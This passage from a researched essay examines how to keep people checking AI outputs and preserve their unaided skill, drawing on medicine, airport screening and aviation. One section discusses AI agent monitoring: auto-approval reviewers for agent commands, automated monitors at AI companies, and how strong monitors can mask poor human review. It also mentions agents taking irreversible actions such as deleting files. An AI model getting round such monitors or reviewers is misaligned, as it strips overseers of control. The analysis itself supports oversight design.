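In dermatology, too, the counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who saw its answers. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the food pipe, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that in the trial where access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it.

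Skill may also matter less as AI gets better. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* used a model to simulate clinicians' decisions on complex tasks, without observing real clinicians. When the AI was right half the time, simulated clinicians with no experience made errors in 41% of decisions, and those with ten years' experience made errors in 34%. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the error rates were 9% and 8%.

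The objection is convincing for routine cases where the AI has proved much more accurate than the people checking it. In those cases, training everyone to overrule it could take years of study and make the results worse. But the eardrum study probably favoured the AI. The study's images came from the hospital that supplied the AI's training data, and the researchers excluded every image that two specialists diagnosed differently. The doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each image.

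Many of the doctors' new errors weren't deliberate overrides either. Across all 13 doctors, 46 correct diagnoses became wrong in the second session, and 33 of those had originally matched the AI's diagnoses. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 to the doctors' inconsistency between sessions.

### Which skills are worth keeping

In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue that deskilling is a legitimate concern only once AI fully automates a task, which they think is far off in medicine. They expect doctors to move on to harder work, as mathematicians did after calculators arrived. For catching errors, though, skill matters most before full automation, when hospitals still rely on doctors to notice the AI's mistakes. Oettl and colleagues themselves say that validating AI systems will require deep medical knowledge.

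Human skill would still be valuable in at least four situations, even if the AI were better than experts on average. One is an outage, when a hospital can postpone routine mammograms for two days but someone has to read a stroke patient's scan immediately. This is a reason to have enough people on every shift who can read urgent scans without AI, though not for everyone to keep every skill.

Unusual cases are another, because an AI that is excellent on common diseases may do badly on rare ones. If it were wrong on 30% of rare cases and the professors' *d* and *f* stayed the same, their checks would correct 22 diagnoses in every 100 and spoil 7. But doctors also find rare diseases hard, so skill at routine cases may not be enough. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased AI answer about a rare blood disease often kept their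 original answer or gave a worse one.

Conditions can also change after a hospital has tested its AI. A new scanner may produce images unlike those the AI was trained on, and someone who can read the images unaided may notice the resulting errors before they turn up in an audit. Human skills can go out of date too. Germenis argues that medicine increasingly regroups patients by molecular features and predicted risk, so a doctor may keep her skill but find that it no longer fits the categories she has to work with. Doctors would then need to understand why a category exists as well as how to recognise it.

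Finally, people need expertise to evaluate AI. Yi and colleagues could report that their AI was 95% accurate, and that professors often overruled it wrongly, only because two specialists had established the correct diagnoses. A biopsy or the patient's later health can sometimes supply the right answer, but much of the work people give to AI, such as summarising a contract, has no such test.

A small team of experts could evaluate an AI system, so not every user needs to be an expert. If the true error rate is 5%, the team could estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points by checking a random sample of 1,000 outputs. But the team's members would still have to develop their expertise. Routine cases are an important part of that training, and they are also the easiest to hand over to AI.

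## Ways to keep people checking

Even an expert can't catch errors in output she doesn't check. Employers can try to raise the checking rate *v*, raise the detection rate *d*, or make each check easier or more worthwhile.

### Planting errors

An employer can mix known errors into the AI's output and immediately tell people which ones they caught and missed. This makes errors more common, which should raise *d*, and gives people more reason to look for them, which should raise *v*.

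Airports have long used threat image projection to keep security officers checking bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that also alerts officers when they have missed a planted image.

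Laboratory experiments support the idea. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments. In one, students searched for two rare letters, and planting extra copies raised the share of real targets they found from 69% to 74%. False alarms stayed below 2%. But when the researchers planted only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. Planting false citations in AI-drafted briefs may therefore do little to help lawyers notice a missing argument.

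The longest field evidence comes from Buser and colleagues, who analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw over four years at a European airport. Detection of these images rose over time. The officers may have become more skilled, or may have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The study had no comparison group without planted images. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports that had adopted planted images detected more threats than airports that had not.

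The scores seem to reflect real ability, since officers who detected more planted images were also better at finding prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. But it took about 100 planted images per officer to roughly separate stronger from weaker officers. Someone who handles 20 AI outputs a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would take about eight months to see 100 planted errors.

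Planted errors can also help when someone else bears some of the consequences of a mistake. The bookkeeper whose colleague does half of her repairs saves herself only 0.9 minutes by checking an entry, and a check takes 1.5 minutes, so she stops checking. Suppose her employer plants errors in 2% of entries, and each one she misses means an hour of retraining for her. A check then saves her another 0.02 × 0.75 × 60 = 0.9 minutes, for a total of 1.8 minutes, so she has good reason to keep checking.

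The method fails if people learn to tell planted errors from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images. About a third looked unrealistic in some way, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. An officer could score well by looking for these flaws without getting better at finding real weapons. The difficulty of the planted errors matters too. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest.

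People may also stop using a good AI if they mistake planted errors for its own. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in an experiment with 577 participants that people use an AI less after seeing it make more errors. Immediate feedback on which errors were planted should reduce this problem. It also lets the employer remove a planted error before anyone acts on it.

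### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who has to record her own reading before the software shows its answer can't skip comparing the two. This requirement raises *v*, and it may raise *d* by protecting a correct reading from the AI's influence. It might have helped the readers in the pilot study of mammograms. When they worked with the AI, they missed many more of the cancers it failed to mark than when they worked alone.

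Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, intuitive judgement so that the person has to think analytically. Other forms include checklists and having doctors name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than showing people explanations of its recommendations. However, people tended to perform better with the designs they liked less. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, so those most likely to accept an answer without thinking may gain the least.

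Later work suggests that the effect of forcing also depends on the task and the design. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, describes an experiment in which people engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that overly disruptive forcing can increase mental load, worsen performance or reduce trust.

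People may also stick with a wrong first answer. Some may have done so in the mammogram experiments, although searching alone first reduced missed cancers overall.

The main drawback is the extra time. If a radiologist takes four minutes to read a scan herself and one minute to review the AI's reading, requiring her own answer on 60 scans a day would add three hours. Requiring it on a random tenth would add 18 minutes, but might do little for the other 54 scans. De Jong points out that organisations face pressure to choose a rival tool without the delay.

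Answering first is also impractical for long outputs. A manager who must summarise a sixty-page contract before seeing the AI's summary saves no time by using the AI. She could instead list what she most needs to know, such as the notice period, and look up those clauses in the contract.

### Directing checks to where they matter most

People can catch more errors with the same number of checks if they check the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and software flags 100 outputs as uncertain, including 40 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who detects 80% of errors would catch 32 by checking the flagged outputs, but only about 4 by checking 100 at random. She should also check unflagged outputs where a mistake would do great harm.

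The first well-chosen check can be especially valuable. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of a set of drafts and limited how many figures an AI reviewer could look up. With one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught all of them.

People who check only flagged outputs miss errors the software doesn't recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in a US food-assistance programme. The table shows how many jurisdictions reached the study's target.

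| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Staff review flagged cases only | Staff also do ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

In a simulation, even perfect flagging of the detectable errors helped less than adding ordinary reviews, which could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. The simulation doesn't show how real staff would treat an unflagged case. They might take the missing flag as a sign that the case is fine.

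Some kinds of error are particularly hard for AI to flag. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. A reviewer who relies on AI flags should therefore look for missing information herself.

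### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, someone works out the right answer for a random sample of outputs, including those that users accepted without checking. The audit shows people how often the AI is wrong, which they need to know to decide when to check, but it doesn't raise *v* or *d* by itself.

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and a perfect auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one error is

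1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of outputs are wrong, an auditor who checks 60 of them and catches every error has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. An auditor who detects only 80% of errors would find at least one 91% of the time. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, a perfect auditor would find an error 45% of the time.

If the error rate is 5%, an auditor who makes sixty checks will usually find at least one error, but sixty checks are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the auditor finds three errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 14%.

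An audit gives people some of the outcome feedback they lack. Suppose the emergency doctor accepts 600 X-ray readings from her software, and 30 are wrong. A specialist rereads a random 60 and looks up what later happened to those patients. On average, he finds three of the errors and tells her about them. Some may involve patients who recovered without treatment or went to another hospital, whom she would never have heard about otherwise. She still doesn't learn about the other 27 errors, and the specialist can be wrong too, especially if he sees the software's answer before forming his own.

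The results could also persuade someone to start checking again. The user who counted 40 outputs as correct after checking only ten of them ended up with an estimated error rate of 2% and stopped checking. If an audit of 60 other outputs finds three errors, her estimate rises to

(1 + 3) / (10 + 40 + 60) ≈ 3.6%.

In her case, checks are worthwhile above 2.5%, so she should resume.

No published trial seems to have tested whether random audits keep users checking AI output. When Lijo told an AI reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more when the rate was higher, but people may respond differently.

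An audit can also reveal when targeted checks have stopped working. In the example with 100 flagged outputs, the 900 unflagged ones contain 10 errors, so an audit of 60 of them would find at least one error about half the time. If the flagging software broke down and left 45 errors among the 900, the audit would find at least one about 95% of the time.

Auditing 60 outputs takes an expert ten hours if each one takes ten minutes. The auditor should choose the sample after users have accepted the outputs, because users who know which outputs will be audited may check only those. Audits are also a poor defence against irreversible mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because they find the mistake after the damage is done.

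### Fewer and better-placed prompts

Prompting people before every action makes them do many checks that aren't worthwhile. If one of 100 commands is dangerous and software automatically approves 90 of the harmless ones, the user sees only ten prompts, one of which is for the dangerous command. Reading each prompt is then ten times as valuable, and the user should be less tired and less likely to miss a rare danger.

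The software might let a dangerous command through without showing it to the user. Suppose users catch 14% of dangerous commands when they see every prompt, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, and the software shows them 90% of the dangerous ones. They would then have to catch at least 16% of the dangerous commands they see for the change to improve safety. That seems achievable with a tenth as many prompts, but a user who already caught 80% would have to catch 89%.

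The wording of warnings may also affect whether people check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that people mostly knew already that AI can make mistakes and disliked general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes". It recommends clear advice on how to check a result. For example, an AI legal assistant could tell a lawyer to open the cited judgment and look for the quoted sentence. Such advice makes a check easier to start, but people's opinions of a warning don't show whether it makes them check more.

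In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend deliberate interruptions at strategic points, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating staff. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers usually changed positions about every 20 minutes.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests that when people trust the AI a lot, the system should show them reasons it might be wrong. This could avoid tiring people who are already sceptical, but the system would first have to estimate each person's trust.

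### Replacing human approval with automated review

Another option is to have a second AI system check the first. Claude Code's auto mode does this for an agent's actions. It lets apparently safe actions proceed, blocks risky ones, and asks the user only after repeated blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

Whether this improves safety depends on what it replaces. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of them and the human testers blocked 13.6%. The reviewer's rate also stayed steady through the session, while the testers' rate fell. The table is based on the assumption that people and the automated reviewer miss commands independently of each other.

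| Who reviews the command | Dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|
| A person who catches 13.6% | 86% |
| The automated reviewer | 11% |
| Both | 10% |
| A careful person who catches 80% | 20% |
| The careful person and the automated reviewer | 2% |

Removing a person who clicks through prompts barely reduces safety, but about five times as many dangerous commands would get through without the careful person. Automated review is also clearly better for users who had switched off permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions another alternative, a sandbox, which isolates the agent to limit the damage it can do. Sandboxes are safe but take a lot of work to maintain.

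The commands in the test were clearly dangerous, so the reviewer might do much worse on subtle ones. AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes as each other. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used several AI agents to look for security flaws, documents three cases in which all the agents agreed on a wrong finding. The agents also all rejected one real flaw, which the researchers recovered only because a person overruled the agents. Using different models may help, since Litvak found that AI systems' errors were only partly correlated.

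If automated review handles routine commands, a programmer won't get better at reading them, and the cases that do reach her may be unusually hard. She loses little practice, though, if she had already been approving prompts without reading them. She may also learn to approve requests without checking them if most turn out to be harmless actions that the automated reviewer blocked by mistake. No study seems to have measured either effect.

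AI companies already rely heavily on automated review of their own agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. Each week at Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work, and people review about 50. At that rate, staff would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags if an incident produced that many, though they could probably work faster in an emergency.

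Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a test of how well these human reviewers catch problems. They propose planting flaws, such as a hidden vulnerability in a code change, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. But good monitors could hide poor human review. If the monitors catch 95% of planted flaws and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the share that gets past both rises only from 2% to 4%. So companies would also need to send some planted flaws straight to the reviewers.

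### Whether people grow used to these measures

De Jong warns that people may learn to respond to a repeated prompt without thinking, as they do with security warnings. For example, a doctor who has to enter her own diagnosis first may start typing the most common one to see the AI's answer sooner. There is little evidence on whether this happens, because most experiments last a single session.

| Measure | Longest evidence | Whether people grow used to it |
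|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Four years at an airport | Detection rose, but officers may have learned to recognise the images |
| Cognitive forcing | Mostly single sessions | Unknown |
| Targeted checks | Simulations and short tests of AI systems | Unknown |
| Random audits | No trial with AI users | Unknown |
| Fewer prompts | No trial over weeks or months | Testers caught less after many prompts, but nobody has shown that fewer prompts prevent this |
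| Automated review | Steady within a session | Effect on users' own checking unknown |

Varying a prompt's appearance may slow habituation, but it doesn't make a pointless prompt worth reading. De Jong cites a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues (2015) in which changing how warnings looked reduced habituation.

Planted errors have the advantage of letting a hospital measure whether its doctors are still checking. If it requires doctors to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and they catch fewer planted errors each month, it can see that the requirement is no longer enough. The hospital would have to keep the planted errors equally difficult and replace them often so that doctors can't catch them from memory.

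## Ways to keep and build unaided skill

Persuading a doctor to check every AI output does little good if she can no longer recognise the errors. To keep her skill, she has to do some of the work without AI and find out how well she did it. Airlines face the same problem with autopilots, and for more than a decade regulators have been urging them to let pilots practise flying by hand.

### Manual flying as a precedent

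The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, encouraged airlines to promote manual flying. A second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), advised them to have pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps sometimes the entire flight. The captain decides when, taking into account the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is.

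The FAA's fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends practising with different combinations of aids switched off. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the flight director still has a display showing him how to steer. If he turns off the flight director too, he has to work out how to steer himself. This matters because the 747 pilots struggled most with the mental side of flying.

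Simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse with passengers on board. But the FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that their results may not show their underlying skill. It also recommends unexpected tests, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

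The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence for them. The working group behind *Recommendation 16-9*, which an FAA advisory committee adopted in 2016, knew of no evidence for any particular amount of practice. A hospital that wants to copy aviation therefore can't look there for how much practice is enough.

### Whether the guidance has preserved pilots' skill

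Nobody seems to have shown that guidance encouraging pilots to practise manual flying has worked. The best evidence that practice helps comes from comparing pilots who get different amounts of it. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, tested 57 Airbus pilots. Those with little practice varied widely in how well they flew, while those with a lot flew consistently well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, and found that the groups differed significantly in how accurately they flew a manual approach. But long-haul captains differ from short-haul first officers in many other ways, including age, and neither study tested what happens when an airline adopts the guidance.

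The guidance also can't work if airlines ignore it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), the FAA was still proposing a survey to learn how airlines had responded to its 2017 alert. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article, reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Some commented that many airlines discourage or even prohibit manual practice on ordinary flights. Others said pilots avoid it because they fear small deviations will show up in flight data. Less experienced pilots reportedly practised less than experienced ones, although they probably need it more.

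These are opinions from a small survey, but hospitals could easily create the same problem. If a doctor's results on days without AI count towards her annual appraisal, she has a good reason to keep the AI on.

### What practice without AI costs patients

Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling*, advice for the National Health Service last reviewed in 2023, suggests that staff might handle some cases without AI. This would preserve their skill and let hospitals keep comparing the AI with people on current patients. The opinion article *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) recommends scheduled sessions without digital aids for trainees, and accepts that these involve some inefficiency and risk.

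If the AI helps, patients bear part of that risk. In the meta-analysis that Zhou cites, AI raised the ADR by 8 percentage points. If a hospital that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year switched the AI off for 100 of them, its doctors would find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients, though few of the missed growths would become cancerous.

The practice could still benefit patients overall. Doctors who never practise without the AI might gradually do worse even with it on. If practice prevented a fall of at least 0.8 percentage points across all 1,000 colonoscopies, it would make up for the 8 patients. None of the colonoscopy studies could have detected a change that small, so nobody knows whether the trade is worthwhile.

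Hospitals can avoid much of the downside of having doctors practice without AI. A radiologist can read a scan alone and then check the AI's answer before she signs the report, so the patient still benefits from the AI and the radiologist loses only some time. During a colonoscopy, a colleague could watch the AI's output on a second screen and point out anything the doctor missed before she moves on. But the practice would be less realistic if the doctor searched less carefully because she expected her colleague to catch her mistakes.

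Doctors can also practise on past cases with known diagnoses, where nobody's care is at stake. A recorded colonoscopy lets them practise recognising growths, but not steering the camera to expose them. A simulator could let them practise steering too. According to Halldale, the aviation trainer Sunjoo Advani warns that simulators are very forgiving and lack the fatigue and surprises of real flying, so he wants pilots to practise both in simulators and on real flights.

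Hospitals could also follow the captains who choose calm weather, and switch the AI off only for low-risk patients when there is plenty of time. But doctors would then get the least practice on difficult cases, where they may need their skill most.

### Testing qualified staff

People are poor judges of whether they have kept a skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they had remained highly skilled, but flew every test manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. A hospital that asked its radiologists whether their unaided skills had declined might get equally misleading answers.

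A hospital could give each radiologist a set of new scans every year to read without AI, including some that the AI tends to misread. Anyone who did badly could practise for a month and take another test. The test would show how well radiologists read scans when they know they are being scored. They may search less thoroughly on an ordinary day, so the hospital would also have to monitor their everyday work without AI.

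### Why one doctor's decline is hard to detect

Suppose an endoscopist has a true ADR of 28% and performs 100 colonoscopies without AI. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 100) ≈ 0.088,

or about nine percentage points. Through chance alone, her measured ADR could easily be anywhere from 19% to 37%. If her true ADR fell by six points, as the average did in the Polish study, her results could look perfectly normal.

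Comparing two periods is even harder, because chance affects both. The table shows how likely a hospital is to detect a real fall from 28% to 22% at the usual 5% significance level.

| Unaided colonoscopies in each period | Margin on the ADR in the first period | Margin on the change | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 points | 12.0 points | 16% |
| 400 | 4.4 points | 6.0 points | 50% |
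| 800 | 3.1 points | 4.2 points | 79% |

Following one doctor until she has done 800 colonoscopies without AI would take 16 years if she performs 500 a year and does a tenth of them without AI. Even reaching 100 would take two years, and she could have been missing growths for most of that time.

The other way is to pool the doctors' results. If eight doctors each do 100 unaided colonoscopies in each period, the hospital has about a 79% chance of noticing an average fall of six points in their ADR. Pooling helps show whether AI is harming the whole department. It doesn't help much to identify one struggling doctor, because if only her ADR falls by six points, the average falls by less than one point. The average could also fall because the patients have changed, as may have happened in Poland, so the hospital should compare its results with those of similar hospitals.

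A test on recorded cases would be far more sensitive. Most patients in whom a doctor finds no adenoma don't have one, so their colonoscopies provide little information about her skill. Suppose 35% of patients have one adenoma each. An adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28% means that she finds 80% of the adenomas, and an ADR of 22% means that she finds 63%. If she watched 100 clips with one adenoma each before the decline and 100 comparable clips after it, the hospital would have about a 78% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to mix in clips without adenomas so that she couldn't score well by reporting one every time. The test wouldn't measure how well she exposes the bowel, so it can't replace monitoring of real colonoscopies.

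### Giving trainees access in stages

Some schools and researchers want trainees to learn a task before AI does it for them. AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) summarises a pilot study of AI scribes (software that drafts a doctor's notes) in a residency programme. The paper proposes that residents master note-writing before they get a scribe, and then edit every draft it produces. Writing a note makes a resident decide which of the patient's symptoms matter and how they fit together, work she might skip if she only approves a draft.

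Early training can still include AI output for students to correct. *From authoring to editing* proposes introducing students to errors in AI-written notes before their clinical placements, then having them apply what they have learned with patients.

A school can give trainees access to AI after a certain year or after they pass a test without it. Going by year is easier to run, but some trainees will get access before they are ready and others will wait for no reason. A test avoids this if it measures the skill that the AI would take over.

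No trial seems to have compared staged access with immediate access, and the case for staging depends mostly on the learning research behind the never-skilling argument. The three Polish endoscopists who trained with AI later did better without it than three who trained without it, which is a reason not to assume that early access does harm. Delaying AI can also harm patients. In the Hong Kong trial, AI raised the least experienced trainees' ADR by about 18 percentage points. A beginner who saw 100 patients without AI would therefore miss adenomas in about 18 of them that AI would have helped her find, unless her supervisor used it to catch them.

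Trainees can avoid much of this trade-off by answering before they see the AI's answer, since the patient still benefits from the AI. But someone has to tell them which answer was right. The residents in *Learning from the machine* had no teacher to do this and seem to have learned little from the AI. For study away from patients, AI tutors that give hints are safer than chatbots that give full answers, judging by the Turkish school trial.

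Schools should test trainees without AI before they qualify, however much access to it they have during training. If the exam had 40 scans and a pass mark of 32, a resident who reads 65% of scans correctly alone would fail about 97% of the time, and one who reads 90% correctly would fail less than 2% of the time. El Tarhouny and Farghaly also want assessments to examine how trainees reason, and to have them produce answers as well as recognise them. For example, an examiner could ask for the possible causes of a patient's chest pain without offering a list.

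### The DEFT-AI framework

DEFT-AI is a way for supervisors to discuss a case with a trainee who has used AI. Abdulnour and colleagues proposed it in their *New England Journal of Medicine* review, building on an older teaching method called DEFT (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching). *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the review, describes what the supervisor does at each step.

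Suppose a resident sees a 58-year-old woman with sudden, constant dizziness and vomiting. A chatbot suggests an inflamed nerve in the inner ear, and the resident agrees. The resident's supervisor notices that the patient can't stand without help, which makes a stroke more likely. He arranges urgent stroke care and then goes through the case with the resident.

| Step | What the supervisor does | In this case |
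|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Asks how she reasoned, what she asked the AI, and whether its answer replaced her own | She asked the chatbot before making her own list of causes, and didn't mention that the patient couldn't stand |
| Evidence | Asks what supports and opposes the diagnosis and how she verified the AI's answer, and may have her present the case without AI | Presenting it again, she realises that an ear problem alone would seldom leave someone unable to stand |
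| Feedback | Has her reflect on what she missed, then gives his own view | She says she stopped at the first plausible answer, and he points out that she never looked for evidence against it |
| Teaching | Teaches the medicine and how to use AI well | He shows her how to examine a dizzy patient for signs of stroke, and suggests giving the chatbot all the findings |

Finally, he advises her on how to use AI next time. For risky or uncertain tasks, Abdulnour and colleagues recommend working like a "centaur", dividing the work with the AI and keeping the critical decisions for oneself. For well-defined, low-risk tasks, a trainee can work like a "cyborg" and use AI throughout. The resident should therefore list the possible causes of the next patient's dizziness herself before she consults the chatbot, but she could use it from the start to draft a leaflet about dizziness.

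In the teaching slides *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Hill turns the framework into short questions for ward rounds, such as "How did you verify what it told you?" A resident who can't answer may have had no independent basis for her conclusion.

No study seems to have tested whether DEFT-AI builds or preserves skill. It plausibly would, because trainees have to explain their reasoning and receive corrections. But it takes time, and supervisors can use it only if they know that a trainee consulted AI. El Tarhouny and Farghaly add that trainees often know more about the technology than their teachers do. A trial would have to give the comparison group as much case discussion, without the questions about AI, because any extra teaching might help. Both groups would then have to diagnose new patients without AI.

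### Rules and recommendations

US rules require airline pilots to train in manually flown manoeuvres such as stall recovery and an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure. Practising manual flying on ordinary flights is recommended but not required. There are also non-binding recommendations in *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a bulletin that EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, revised in June 2025.

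Some medical schools have set rules for how their trainees use AI. The University of British Columbia Faculty of Medicine's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* (2026) tells students not to have AI independently generate lists of possible diagnoses or treatment plans. Students may not use AI scribes on their own in their first three years, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent. The guide also adapts DEFT-AI into questions students ask themselves, starting with what they would diagnose before using AI. WMed's *Residents and Fellows*, guidance from a medical school in Michigan, requires residents to follow their department's AI policy and says they may have to meet competency-based expectations.

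AAAAI, the specialty society for US allergists, offers only advice. Its *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026) recommends DEFT-AI to doctors who train specialists and suggests using AI for practice tests and simulated patients.

| Source | Status | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| US airline training rules | Binding on airlines | Pilots train in certain manually flown manoeuvres |
| FAA guidance, 2022 | Advice | Airlines encourage manual flying on ordinary flights |
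| EASA, 2025 | Advice | Covers manual flying in training and operations |
| University of British Columbia Faculty of Medicine, 2026 | Instructions to its own students | No AI-generated diagnoses, and limits on AI scribes by year |
| WMed | Policy for its own residents | Supervised use under departmental rules |
| AAAAI, 2026 | Advice | Supervisors use DEFT-AI |
| Health Education England, 2023 | Advice | Staff may handle some cases without AI |

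None of these medical documents requires qualified doctors to practise or take regular tests without AI. The two schools' rules govern how trainees use AI, so a trainee could follow them all and still lose the skill ten years after qualifying.
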